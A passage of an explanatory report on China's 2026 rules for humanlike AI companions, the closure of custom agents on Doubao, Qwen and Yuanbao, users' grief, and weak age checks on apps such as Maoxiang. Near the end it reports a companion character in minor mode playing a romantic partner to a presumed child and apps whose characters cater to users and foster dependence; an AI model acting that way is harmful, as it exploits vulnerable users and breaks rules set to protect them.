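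A lawyer told Liu and colleagues that it was very risky to run standard tools and humanlike services in one app, with one control system for two sets of rules. The lawyer considered ByteDance's use of a separate app the most compliant solution then available. Analysts told Lv that other companies might do the same.

Chen Yuli also explains why a public gallery is riskier than private characters. When a user makes an agent and keeps it private, any harm is limited. Once the company puts the agent in rankings, search results or recommendations, the company is helping to spread it and can't easily blame the user who made it. This reasoning could have supported a compromise of closing the galleries but letting people keep their own agents. Private companions would still have fallen under the Measures, but private tutors and recipe agents would have been a much smaller problem.

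Containment fits ByteDance best, because it directed users to a character-chat app. Alibaba didn't direct Qwen users to a companion app of its own, and 甄's report mentions no such offer from Tencent. Chen Yuli reads Alibaba's decision as a refusal to take on extra risk for a feature that wasn't central to Qwen. Containment also only partly explains why ByteDance removed tools along with companions. ByteDance may have found it simpler to remove the whole agent section than to divide it, but a character-chat app is a poor substitute for a spreadsheet helper.

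### Would age checks or paid access have been enough?

Some users thought the companies had gone much too far. 吕 quotes people who argued that the companies could have required real-name verification if the concern was children, or charged for companions instead of closing them. 吕 also notes that the companies did not adapt the agents technically or sort them by risk. Because people could still build humanlike characters in other ByteDance products, some users felt the company had moved the compliance problem without solving it.

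Real-name checks would have helped companies enforce the ban on virtual partners for minors, but Just Security points out that children can register with an adult's identity or phone number. Many of the other duties also protect adults, so a company would still have to respond if a 40-year-old with a verified account became dependent on a companion or threatened suicide.

Charging for access would have helped more with costs than with the legal problem. A subscription might have kept out some children and left fewer users to monitor. But it would also have given the company a direct financial interest in keeping people attached to their characters, which is awkward under rules that forbid inducing dependence.

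The users' argument is stronger as a case for a smaller service. The Measures would have allowed ByteDance or Alibaba to offer a paid section for verified adults, with crisis support and a limited number of characters, and to keep simple tools outside it. This would have cost money and left some legal risk, so a company might understandably decline, but the rules did not force the companies to close everything.

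Experts quoted in state media also denied that the rules had ended custom agents. Huang Wenhong, the industry researcher quoted in Cui Shuang's article, expected the rules to raise compliance costs and squeeze out low-quality or sexually suggestive agents in the short term, but thought they would help agents for education, office work and elder care in the longer term. An industry analyst told Ma and Zhang that the closures were not a setback for agent development. These were early forecasts in outlets that generally support government policy, and they have not yet come true for custom agents in the three apps.

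Xue was more cautious, telling 每日经济新闻 that companies that can meet the requirements can offer these services, while those that can't, or that see hidden dangers, may postpone them.

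## How did users respond to losing their companions?

Some users grieved deeply, while others were angry at the companies or suspicious of the government's motives. Some parents were relieved. Studies of earlier closures and updates suggest that losing an AI companion can cause real grief. But nobody seems to have published a count of complaints or a survey of people who lost agents on the three Chinese apps, so it is unclear how common any of these reactions was.

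### People who lost a companion

Most of the detailed accounts come from a few sets of interviews. Fu's Associated Press story *‘I still miss him’* (2026), which Fortune carried on August 10, and Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) feature users whose AI companions were romantic partners or confidants. The Paper's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) and Ziniu News feature people who had used AI to recreate someone who had died. Liu and colleagues also interviewed a school student, Ruirui. Some of the names may be pseudonyms.

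| User | Character | Length of use | What the user got from it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Linlin, 24 | Boyfriend | Two years, about 700,000 words | Romance | Fu |
| Li, 24, postgraduate | Scaramouche, from the game *Genshin Impact* | About two years | Relief from stress and self-doubt | Sixth Tone |
| Chen | Her ex-boyfriend | Since November 2025, over 35,000 messages | A way to say what she had bottled up | Sixth Tone |
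| Ruirui, about to start her last school year | Custom character | Over 200 days | Comfort after bullying | Liu and colleagues |
| Luo Mengmeng | Grandfather, who died in 2023 | Since 2025 | Everyday conversation | The Paper |
| Ms Liu | Boyfriend, who died in June 2026 | A few weeks | A reply when she missed him badly | Ziniu News |

The two women called Li could be the same person, since their age and two years of use also match. If so, the English-language coverage is based on even fewer people than it seems.

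Li, a user interviewed by Sixth Tone, soon spent more than five hours a day with Scaramouche. She imagined him beside her in cafés and on the walk home from her lab, and credits him with showing her that she was "a worthy person". She said she understood the business and legal reasons for the closure, but objected to how bluntly ByteDance had carried it out, with little regard for what users had put into these relationships.

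Li Linlin cried for days and never got to say goodbye to her AI companion. From her account, she seems to have used Doubao, which gave 12 days' notice, so she may have missed the announcement. She told Fu that the alternative was "just not the same".

Chen's experience supports both sides of the argument about companions. She had uploaded recordings of her ex-boyfriend's voice and exchanged an average of more than 130 messages a day with the agent. The agent was more attentive than he had been, and she began to value it more than her real memories of him. She became addicted, and the chats made her cling to the past.

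The closure didn't end one Doubao user's habit of using an AI copy of her ex, though a supporter of the new rules could reasonably say that she needed to stop. She joined a rights-protection group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of him on a different platform. None of it felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

(By July 20, Doubao had a one-click way to move agents' settings to Maoxiang, its customer service told Ziniu News. The move did not satisfy Chen.)

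Ruirui is probably a minor, but the rules wouldn't necessarily forbid an AI character that comforts her after bullying. She lost her companion because ByteDance or Alibaba shut down the whole companion feature.

### Characters modelled on the dead

*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) studies how people reconstruct memories with "deadbots", researchers' term for chatbots that imitate dead people.

Luo Mengmeng had already made several fictional agents when she thought of making one of her grandfather. She typed in his personality and habits. None of the app's voices sounded like him, so she sent his old voice messages to a seller on the shopping site Taobao, who cloned his voice.

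On the night before the shutdown, one user avoided talking to her AI companion. She compared herself to someone afraid of injections who looks around the room while waiting for one. Just after midnight she sent him the message "Grandpa" and got a red exclamation mark and a notice that the agent was now private and could not receive messages. Her account suggests that ByteDance cut off at least some user-made characters at the start of July 15, although a reporter could still open recommended characters that afternoon.

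Li Hui told the app only that it was to play her father, that he had died in a car crash in 2015, and that he called her by her childhood name. In their last phone call, she had refused to see him. She told the agent she was sorry, and that she now had a flat, a husband and a child. She told The Paper that she chose to believe her father was on the other end and didn't look for flaws in the replies.

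Lin Yue, whose boyfriend died of bone cancer in April 2026, edited his description five or six times and removed his illness because she wanted him to be healthy in the AI world.

These users generally knew they were talking to an AI. Ms Liu called her agent a painkiller and said it could not replace her boyfriend. She didn't share her daily life with it, and after a while she opened it only when she missed him intensely. A widower with a 12-year-old daughter wrote online that he had kept his wife's soul "in a self-deceiving way". After the announcement, he worried most about saving the chats, since he cried every time he reread them.

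Ma Lingyan, who teaches journalism and communication at Minzu University of China, told Ziniu News that users may experience the closure of such an agent as losing the person a second time. Other people may think it was only a program, which makes it harder for the user to talk about the pain or ask for help. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone much the same and said users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress.

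Ma Lingyan doesn't think companies have to keep an agent running indefinitely, and noted that most had given notice. She suggested a longer transition and referrals to psychological help for users at high risk. These seem like modest requests for a company the size of ByteDance, though it would have had to identify those users.

### Users without a romance or a bereavement

People who had made tutors, recipe helpers or stories hardly appear in the coverage. Many of them could have carried on in ordinary chat. But losing a grammar tutor also makes a less moving article than losing an AI grandfather, so their absence from the interviews is only weak evidence that they didn't mind.

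Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told Fu that she wasn't very attached to AI services. When she moved to the city for her first job and knew nobody her own age, AI gave her someone experienced who would put up with her. She sympathised with people who had lost more.

China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (November 5, 2026) profiles three people who turn to AI for emotional support. The article doesn't mention any of them losing a custom agent, so it shows how people rely on chatbots in general.

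- Zhao Jie, 27, an administrator in Beijing, became so dependent on a chatbot that she felt anxious when she couldn't reach it. She later went back to psychological counselling.
- Wang Meili, a 27-year-old chemist, asked a chatbot for a hug while she waited for a journal editor to reply.
- Zhang Dian, a 23-year-old doctoral student, sought both practical advice and comfort from AI after a car accident in Alaska. He said he was happy to spend more than ten hours a day with AI.

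Sixth Tone's *China's Gen Z Embraces AI* reports a survey in which almost half of the young respondents used AI to meet emotional needs. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao all kept ordinary chat, so the closures left much of this use unaffected.

### How large was the protest?

Fu describes a "flood of complaints", based on posts and screenshots on social media. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, and some started a campaign urging others to phone the authorities and the companies. Fu doesn't report how many people called. There seem to be no published figures for formal complaints or petition signatures, and no reports of a lawsuit over the closures.

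Fortune's headline refers to "millions" of bereft users, but the story doesn't say how many people lost a companion. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* cites a Bloomberg interview with Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages with a Doubao boyfriend, and says the interview was most of the public record at the time. Later interviews have added more cases but no total.

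Social media posts are a poor guide to the typical user, because someone who loses a companion of two years is much more likely to post about it than someone who tried an agent twice. Journalists then look for interviewees among the people who posted. Most of the people they interviewed were young women, which may reflect who used companions, who posted or who agreed to talk.

Even an accurate count of complaints would be hard to interpret, because the number of companion users is unknown. If 10,000 people had complained, they would be about 3% of Doubao's companion users on the earlier guess of 350,000, but only 0.3% on the guess of 3.5 million. The count would also miss people who grieved without complaining, as a woman who had hidden a virtual husband from her family might.

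### Approval and parents' relief

Just Security reports that some parents were relieved because they had worried about how much their small children used AI companions, but it names no parents and gives no numbers. TechRadar's *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships* reports that therapists think the change is for the best. Its headline is wrong, because the law still allows companions for adults.

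In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the psychologist Wang Zhechen of Fudan University says children and older people are more prone to attachment because AI is always available, patient and compliant. Other experts warn that people who get used to conversation without conflict may become worse at real relationships. Xinhua also cites the survey of 8,500 minors, in which more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people.

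That result could justify some of the parents' concern, but it covers AI in general. A child who prefers a chatbot to classmates can still talk to Doubao, so removing the custom agents may have helped less than the parents hoped.

### Did the government want more births?

Song suspects that the government bans virtual companions because they keep women from having children, and Fu says many Chinese people share this suspicion. China's population is shrinking, and the state encourages people to have more babies. The idea predates July. In March, The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It’s a problem for Beijing* (2026) profiled a woman who had been on more than 200 dates with AI boyfriends in a year.

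Some foreign coverage treats raising the birth rate as an established motive for the rules. ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing wants people to stop dating machines and start having babies. Its best evidence is a comment by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, that regulators worry chatbots "could take people out of the marriage market". His opinion is informed and deserves some weight, but he isn't a Chinese official.

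According to Yang Liu's summary of the CAC's questions and answers on the Measures, the regulator's reasons were harm to minors, information security, threats to people's lives and health, and ethical problems, and it did not mention births or marriage. Two of the experts Fu interviewed pointed instead to harms in the United States, where some young people had killed themselves after interacting with AI companions.

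The text of the rules is better evidence of officials' motives than their stated reasons, which may be incomplete. The rules ban virtual partners only for people under 18, whom the state isn't asking to have children. If officials had mainly wanted more births, they would have had good reason to restrict companions for adults in their twenties and thirties.

The public evidence doesn't show that worry about marriage shaped the Measures. Some officials may have had it in mind, since the rules forbid services that aim to replace users' social lives or that damage their real relationships, which could include dating. Worry about marriage is a still weaker explanation for the closures, because the companies chose to remove whole features, including language tutors, which have no obvious effect on the birth rate.

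### What earlier losses did to people

When the American companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, a user named Mike lost his chatbot, Anne. He told Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University who studied the closure as it happened, that he felt he was losing "the love of my life", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*

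*Deletion, Departure, Death* (Banks, 2024) analyses survey answers from 58 Soulmate users, whose reactions ranged from indifference to intense grief. Many knew that the companion wasn't a person but insisted that their feelings were real. A woman in Tianjin expressed a very similar view in a post about her Doubao "AI husband" of two years. She wrote that he wasn't real, but that a string of code had given her "the greatest emotional support", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026).

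The Soulmate study is the closest match to the Chinese closures because the characters disappeared completely. The study is small and its participants volunteered, so it can show what kinds of reaction occur but not how common they are among all users.

The other well-known case is Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after the Italian data protection authority took action against it. The characters stayed, but they answered intimate messages with what the researcher Arelí Rocha calls corporate-sounding scripts. In Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Rocha explains that users mourned because their companions' personalities seemed to have changed. Some called their chatbots "lobotomized".

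Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the same update in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), drawing on users' reactions and separate experiments. They found that people mourned more when they felt that the companion was no longer the same character. This helps explain why Chen was unhappy with her replacements.

Replika gave the feature back to existing users the following month. Doubao's users have had no such reprieve.

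China also had a wave of such losses before the July rules. Earlier in 2026, Yang described in *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media* how young people wrote eulogies for AI partners that had turned colder after updates or vanished when a company closed its servers. Ordinary business decisions can cause this kind of grief without any regulation.

More recent research is relevant to Doubao because it covers another general assistant. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users campaigned to get the old model back. In *“Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human”*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the lack of choice was a major reason private complaints became a protest about users'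 rights. The same thing may have happened in China, where some users asked for a paid option or real-name checks instead of a closure. But everyone in Lai's data had posted about the change, so the study, like the Chinese press coverage, leaves out users who said nothing publicly.

### Do companions relieve loneliness or cause dependence?

People who mourn the agents often say they felt less alone with them, while supporters of the rules point to dependence, and both groups can cite research.

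| Study | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues (2025), *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Experiments, one lasting a week | Talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person |
| Survey reported by The Next Web | 612 users of companion apps in mainland China | More attached users were less lonely and reported higher wellbeing |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025), *The Rise of AI Companions* | Survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, with chat logs from some | People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing |
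| Fang and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* | Four-week experiment with 981 people using ChatGPT | The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable |

The two surveys of companion users had opposite results, and neither can show cause and effect because each measured people only once. Lonely people may seek out companions, companions may make people lonely, or both. A user who is happy with a virtual boyfriend may also be more willing to say she is attached to him.

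In the four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat beyond a short daily minimum. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation here too. Participants also used ChatGPT, which is closer to Doubao's ordinary chat than to a character like Scaramouche.

The results may be compatible. A conversation with a companion can make someone feel better that evening, but hundreds of such evenings can leave less time for friends. The short-term benefit has better experimental support because the researchers could compare people who chatted with a companion to people who did something else. Evidence on the long-term effect is weaker because it is hard to randomly assign people to two years with a virtual partner.

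The survey of 612 people is the closest match to Doubao's users in language and country, but its respondents chose dedicated companion apps. Many people used Doubao's agents for study or fun and probably lost less. The Soulmate and Replika research makes it quite likely that some heavy users grieved, including some who never mistook the agent for a person. It can't show whether they recovered within weeks, or whether those who had become dependent, like Chen, were eventually better off.

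Nobody seems to have published a study of how the shutdowns affected users' loneliness. Researchers would have needed to measure it before July 15 and again several months later. They could then have compared the results with those of people on Maoxiang, whose characters kept running.

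## Where did companion chat move, and what safeguards apply there?

ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate character-chat app, while MiniMax's Xingye and several smaller apps competed for them. A few people turned to foreign models such as Google's Gemini. It is unclear how many users moved in total, but Maoxiang's user figures don't suggest that millions went there. Age checks on the companion apps were weak in mid-July. A month later, a newspaper tested eight of the apps and could still skip minor mode on six with one tap.

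### What Maoxiang offers

Maoxiang, which ByteDance launched in March 2024, has more companion features than Doubao had. According to 虎嗅's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026), a profile of the app, users can create a character or join a ready-made story. The characters post updates to a social feed, keep diaries and turn past chats into chapters of a novel.

Most of the extras cost money:

| Item | Price |
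|---|---|
| Basic chat | Free, with advertisements and limits |
| Membership | 25 yuan (about $3.70) a month on automatic renewal |
| "Cat food", the app's currency | 1 yuan for 100 units |
| One chapter of a novel based on the user's chats | 98 units in one user's case, or just under 1 yuan |

Members get longer voice calls and normal reply speeds at busy times. Users spend cat food on diaries, feed posts, special storylines and better chat modes.

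Each payment is tiny, but they add up. One 30-year-old user told 虎嗅 she had bought about 400 chapters and once spent around 500 yuan in a month when she had a lot of time off. After customer service ignored her request for a 2 yuan refund, she paid someone about 200 yuan to export her novels and then left the app.

Accounts differ on how much a person can do for free on Maoxiang. A Doubao user who tried the app told Liu and colleagues that after 15 to 20 minutes of chat, a message said her "energy" had run out. She could wait, watch an advertisement or become a member. But an established Maoxiang user told Jolene, in *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周* (2026), that the app was free and that most of the paid features had never existed in Doubao. Both could be right, since a person who chats for ten minutes a day might never reach the limit.

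### Why users had to rebuild their characters

According to Sixth Tone, the Doubao and Maoxiang servers aren't connected, so a character moved to Maoxiang could not keep its memories. A one-click transfer introduced later copied the character's settings but not its history with the user.

Maoxiang also runs on ByteDance's Doubao model, so moving there should have been easier than switching to another company. But a rebuilt character would still have started with no information about its user. Jolene's Maoxiang user thought newcomers were judging the app unfairly, because any new character takes time to feel familiar.

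### Did ByteDance close the feature to send users to Maoxiang?

After July 4, angry Doubao users left many one-star reviews for Maoxiang in app stores. A rumour spread that ByteDance had closed Doubao's agents to drive traffic to Maoxiang. Jolene contacted several people whose comments appeared in a widely shared screenshot of the claim. Most said they had copied it from other comment sections, and Jolene could not find the original source.

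The suspicion is understandable, because long companion chats in Doubao were free and used a lot of computing power, while ByteDance can charge for them in Maoxiang. Maoxiang earned more than any other AI app on Chinese iPhones in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by 虎嗅.

There is better evidence against the claim:

- A ByteDance employee told Liu and colleagues that the Interim Measures were the direct reason for the closure. The employee was anonymous and had an interest in defending the company, but the timing supports this account.
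- Alibaba and Tencent closed their agents in the same weeks, and neither seems to have sent users to a companion app of its own.
- The money is small for ByteDance. If 100,000 Doubao users had bought memberships, they would have paid about 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year. Maoxiang's iPhone revenue since its launch comes to just over $22 million.
- ByteDance made the move inconvenient. A company that had planned the closure to win customers for Maoxiang would probably have had a good transfer tool ready on July 3.

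ByteDance very likely hoped to keep some of these users, since it recommended Maoxiang in the notice. But it would probably have closed the feature even without Maoxiang.

### Did millions of people move to Maoxiang?

The Doubao closure probably did not cause a jump in Maoxiang's users. Maoxiang has had between 1 and 2 million monthly users for most of its life, with a peak of over 3 million, according to 虎嗅. The number fell during 2025 and then roughly levelled off. The article appeared on October 20 and uses some data from August, but it does not mention a jump after the closure.

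TechNode reported that Doubao had 382 million monthly users. If just 1% of them had moved to Maoxiang, it would have gained 3.8 million people and grown to nearly three times its usual audience or more. An increase of that size would have been hard to miss, but an extra 200,000 or 300,000 users could easily go unnoticed among the normal fluctuations of an app this size.

So either far fewer than 1% of Doubao's users had a companion they wanted to keep, or most of those who did went elsewhere or gave up. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

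Maoxiang users spent an average of 14.8 minutes a day on the app in July, compared with 11.6 for Doubao users. Without a June figure calculated the same way, it is unclear whether the newcomers affected Maoxiang's average.

### Xingye and the smaller apps

Xingye, a character-chat app from the Shanghai company MiniMax, was Maoxiang's closest competitor. It averaged about 301,000 daily users in May, compared with 257,000 for Maoxiang, according to a ranking that Liu and colleagues cite. Caixin's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) reported that both apps' monthly audiences fell by more than 12% in the year to June 2025. The Doubao closure was therefore a rare chance to win new customers.

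Jolene reports that Xingye and other apps offered "one-click move" tools and promised users they would never lose contact with their characters. *AI这一年，倒下的APP们* (象先志, 2026) lists several AI products that closed during the year, including AnuNeko, a chat app that shut on July 29 after less than a year.

Some users cared more about a company's attitude than its technology. One who moved from Doubao to Xingye told Jolene that she no longer trusted big companies, and that smaller ones were at least willing to say they would take people in.

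MiniMax told Liu and colleagues that it had a plan to comply with the Measures and did not expect major changes to its business. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that several other chatbots had an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks. The article doesn't name these chatbots or give numbers.

### Foreign and self-run models

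Some companion users have left Chinese apps. A student preparing for postgraduate entrance exams told 虎嗅 that she switched from Maoxiang to Gemini because her character's replies had become dull and repetitive, even after she paid. Fu also describes people uploading their old chats to other apps to try to recreate a partner.

These routes take more effort. Jolene notes that people in China need special network tools to reach Gemini or ChatGPT. SillyTavern, a role-play program that users set up themselves and connect to a model of their choice, takes a lot of trial and error. Most people who liked Doubao because it was free and simple probably didn't try these options.

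Users who moved their companion chats elsewhere may have lost the protections in the Chinese rules. If someone runs both the program and the model on her own computer, no company sends a reminder after two hours or notices a suicide threat. There seem to be no reliable figures for how many people in China use companions this way.

### Age checks in mid-July

The Measures ban virtual partners for minors, so companion apps have to identify users under 18. Just Security found that Maoxiang's July 15 privacy policy said only that the platform "may" require age verification. Unless users identified themselves as underage, the policy left it to them or their guardians to switch on minor mode.

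Beijing Daily reporters tried several apps as the rules took effect and published the results in *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026). The table combines their findings with those of Feng, who tested some of the same apps.

| App | Identity check for a new adult user | What minors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang | None at the start | See learning characters, but not chat with them |
| Xingye | None at the start | Use a few characters, but not between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. |
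| Zhumengdao | None at the start, though Feng reports that adults must verify | Use a few characters for up to 40 minutes a day |
| MoMood | Name, identity number and emergency contact | Practise English or get emotional guidance |
| EVE | Required | Nothing; adults only |

Beijing Daily, cited by Just Security, reported that four characters remained in Maoxiang's minor mode: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical-Chinese tutor. But when its reporters tapped on the characters, the app displayed a notice that the function was not available in minor mode. At that point, a 15-year-old who broke the rules by not using minor mode could still chat with a virtual boyfriend.

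Maoxiang had some ability to spot children from what they wrote. A user who mentioned growing taller received a warning about minors, and so did a reporter who claimed to be 13. The user could close the warning and keep chatting. This is a weak response to an explicit statement of age, given the duty to identify minors.

Once an app had registered someone as a minor, though, the restrictions were fairly strict. Users told Beijing Daily that they could not change their status back and that characters they had talked to for a long time disappeared from their profiles.

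### What had changed by late August?

In *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), Beijing News reported testing eight companion apps about a month after the rules took effect. Six showed a pop-up about minor mode that a user could dismiss by tapping "I understand". The other two required an identity check but no face scan, so a child could enter an adult's details.

One of the two was probably Maoxiang. Beijing News does not name the app, but its description of the app's minor mode, with an English tutor, a reader of ancient texts, a physics teacher and a homework helper, closely matches the earlier descriptions of Maoxiang. If so, ByteDance had gone from having no identity check at sign-up to requiring one in about five weeks, and the learning characters now worked.

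The article also shows how easily a determined teenager can get around such a check. Zhou Qi, a pupil in her last year of junior high school, had four accounts on one app. She had registered three of them as adult accounts, using the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister. Her parents didn't know. She chatted for two to three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays, and said she had become emotionally dependent on the characters.

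A face scan would have made this harder for her. It would also require every adult who wanted a virtual partner to give the company a picture of their face along with their most private conversations. A reasonable compromise might be to ask for a scan only when an account looks like a child's. The industry commentator Zhang Shule suggested this to Beijing Daily, giving the example of an account active mainly after school and in the holidays.

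Apps did not always protect users they had correctly identified as minors. On the app that Zhou Qi used, the reporter switched on minor mode, opened a story about a young inventor, and spoke to one of its characters as a romantic partner. The character played along and called the reporter "husband". This looks like a clear violation of the ban on virtual partners, and better age checks would not have prevented it.

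### Have the characters become colder?

Many adults complained instead that their characters had become less responsive. Users told Beijing News that characters now often answered with a question or a phrase such as "waiting for your reaction", and that good replies cost more. On one app, a mode advertised as having more romantic tension was free five times a day and then cost 0.02 yuan per use. A user who wanted 100 of these replies a day would pay about 57 yuan a month.

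People in the industry told the newspaper that both the new rules and the apps' existing business models were to blame. The rules plausibly contributed, because a company that has to avoid "excessively catering" to users may well make its characters less eager to please. But Zhou Qi had noticed a decline on her app since the second half of 2025, before the CAC issued the final text of the rules, so compliance can't explain all of it.

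Paid features also give the companies a reason to encourage attachment, even if they comply with every rule on pop-ups. One woman told Huxiu (虎嗅) she was unhappy with Maoxiang but kept paying because she could not bear to leave her favourite characters. A Maoxiang creator told Jolene that although the app blocks many sensitive words, suggestive characters still get more interaction, and the recommendation system then shows them to more people.

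### Enforcement since July 15

The clearest actions against individual companion apps came before the Measures took effect. Feng reports that the internet regulator in Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, had EchoMe removed from app stores in May after the Southern Metropolis Daily exposed its weak youth mode and sexual content. EchoMe was still missing from stores on July 21. MoMood suspended its service on May 21 to make changes and was open again by mid-July.

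After July 15, regulators mostly announced broader campaigns:

- On July 20, the CAC said it was targeting AI software that offered characters with harmful personas and produced suggestive content.
- On September 2, the CAC's notice on the second phase of its AI campaign listed harm to minors and violent or vulgar content among the main targets.
- In September, the CAC published draft State Council rules on children's internet use. 央视新闻's *未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网* (2026) explains that under-16s would have to use minor mode for AI services that could affect their thinking. Companies would also have to file their minor modes with regulators, and serious violations could cost them their licences.

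The draft would close part of the gap in Maoxiang's July policy, because the company could no longer rely on the child or the parents to turn on minor mode. The draft would still depend on the company knowing the user's age.

Some apps seem to have changed little. Feng visited Miaowu, a companion app that had added identity checks, several times after July 15 and still found many sexualised characters, including one described as 16 years old. These visits covered only the first week, so regulators may have acted later.

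Official statistics are not much help. Beijing News's *北京推动未成年人模式从单一App延伸至智能终端* (2026) reports that platforms in the capital had dealt with more than 5.78 million pieces of content that broke rules on minors since the previous year, and that the city had registered 259 generative AI models, but neither number is specific to companions.

It is unclear how many companion services have filed a safety assessment, or whether any regulator has fined one under the Measures. The reports go to regulators, so users may not know whether an app has filed one. App closures are not a reliable measure of enforcement, because companies also close apps that lose money.

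Standards have also been slow to arrive. In August, Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, told Legal Affairs Reference that the principles in the Measures still had to be turned into auditable product designs (*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). Ma Yufei reported in Legal Daily that, as of late November, there was still no accepted way to measure whether a companion caters to its users too much.

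### Did the risk fall, or did it move?

Supporters of the separation argue that dedicated apps are easier to supervise. Everyone on Maoxiang is there for the characters, so ByteDance can apply age checks, time reminders and crisis monitoring to all of them without interrupting people who use a chatbot for other things, such as finding a recipe. A regulator also knows which app to inspect. The economist Zhu Keli told Cheng that the rules would push out small companies with weak controls.

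Just Security is more worried, because the largest platforms closed their features almost overnight while smaller apps kept running. It argues that if users move to apps that are slow to comply, regulators will again act only after harm has happened. The dedicated apps already had a poor record. In March, *AI Chat Apps Expose Minors to Inappropriate Content in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, described companion apps that showed children sexual and violent material despite their age limits.

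The July tests complicate this argument because the smaller apps were not always less careful. MoMood and EVE checked identities from the start, while Maoxiang and Xingye, two of the country's biggest companion apps, let new users in without a check. Miaowu better fits Just Security's concern.

The total harm also depends on how many people stopped using companions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people had companions on Doubao and 20 of them were harmed. After the closure, 400 find a companion elsewhere and 600 stop. If the new apps are just as safe, about 8 of the 400 will be harmed. The new apps would have to be more than two and a half times as harmful for the total to rise above 20. But the 400 who bother to move are probably the most attached, so their rate of harm could be much higher even on an app with equally good safeguards. Some of the 600 may also be harmed by losing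 their companion.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know:

- what share of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao companion users had a new companion three months later, and on which app
- how many hours a week they spent with companions before and after the move
- how many users on each app were really under 18, which would require independent checks as well as the ages people enter
- how often each app recognised a crisis and got help to the user, compared with Doubao before July.

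Regulators may already have some of this information from the safety assessments, and provincial officials could compare Maoxiang's and Xingye's reports over time. The reports would not cover people who moved to Gemini or run a model at home, and they would miss children like Zhou Qi, whose accounts appear to belong to three adults.
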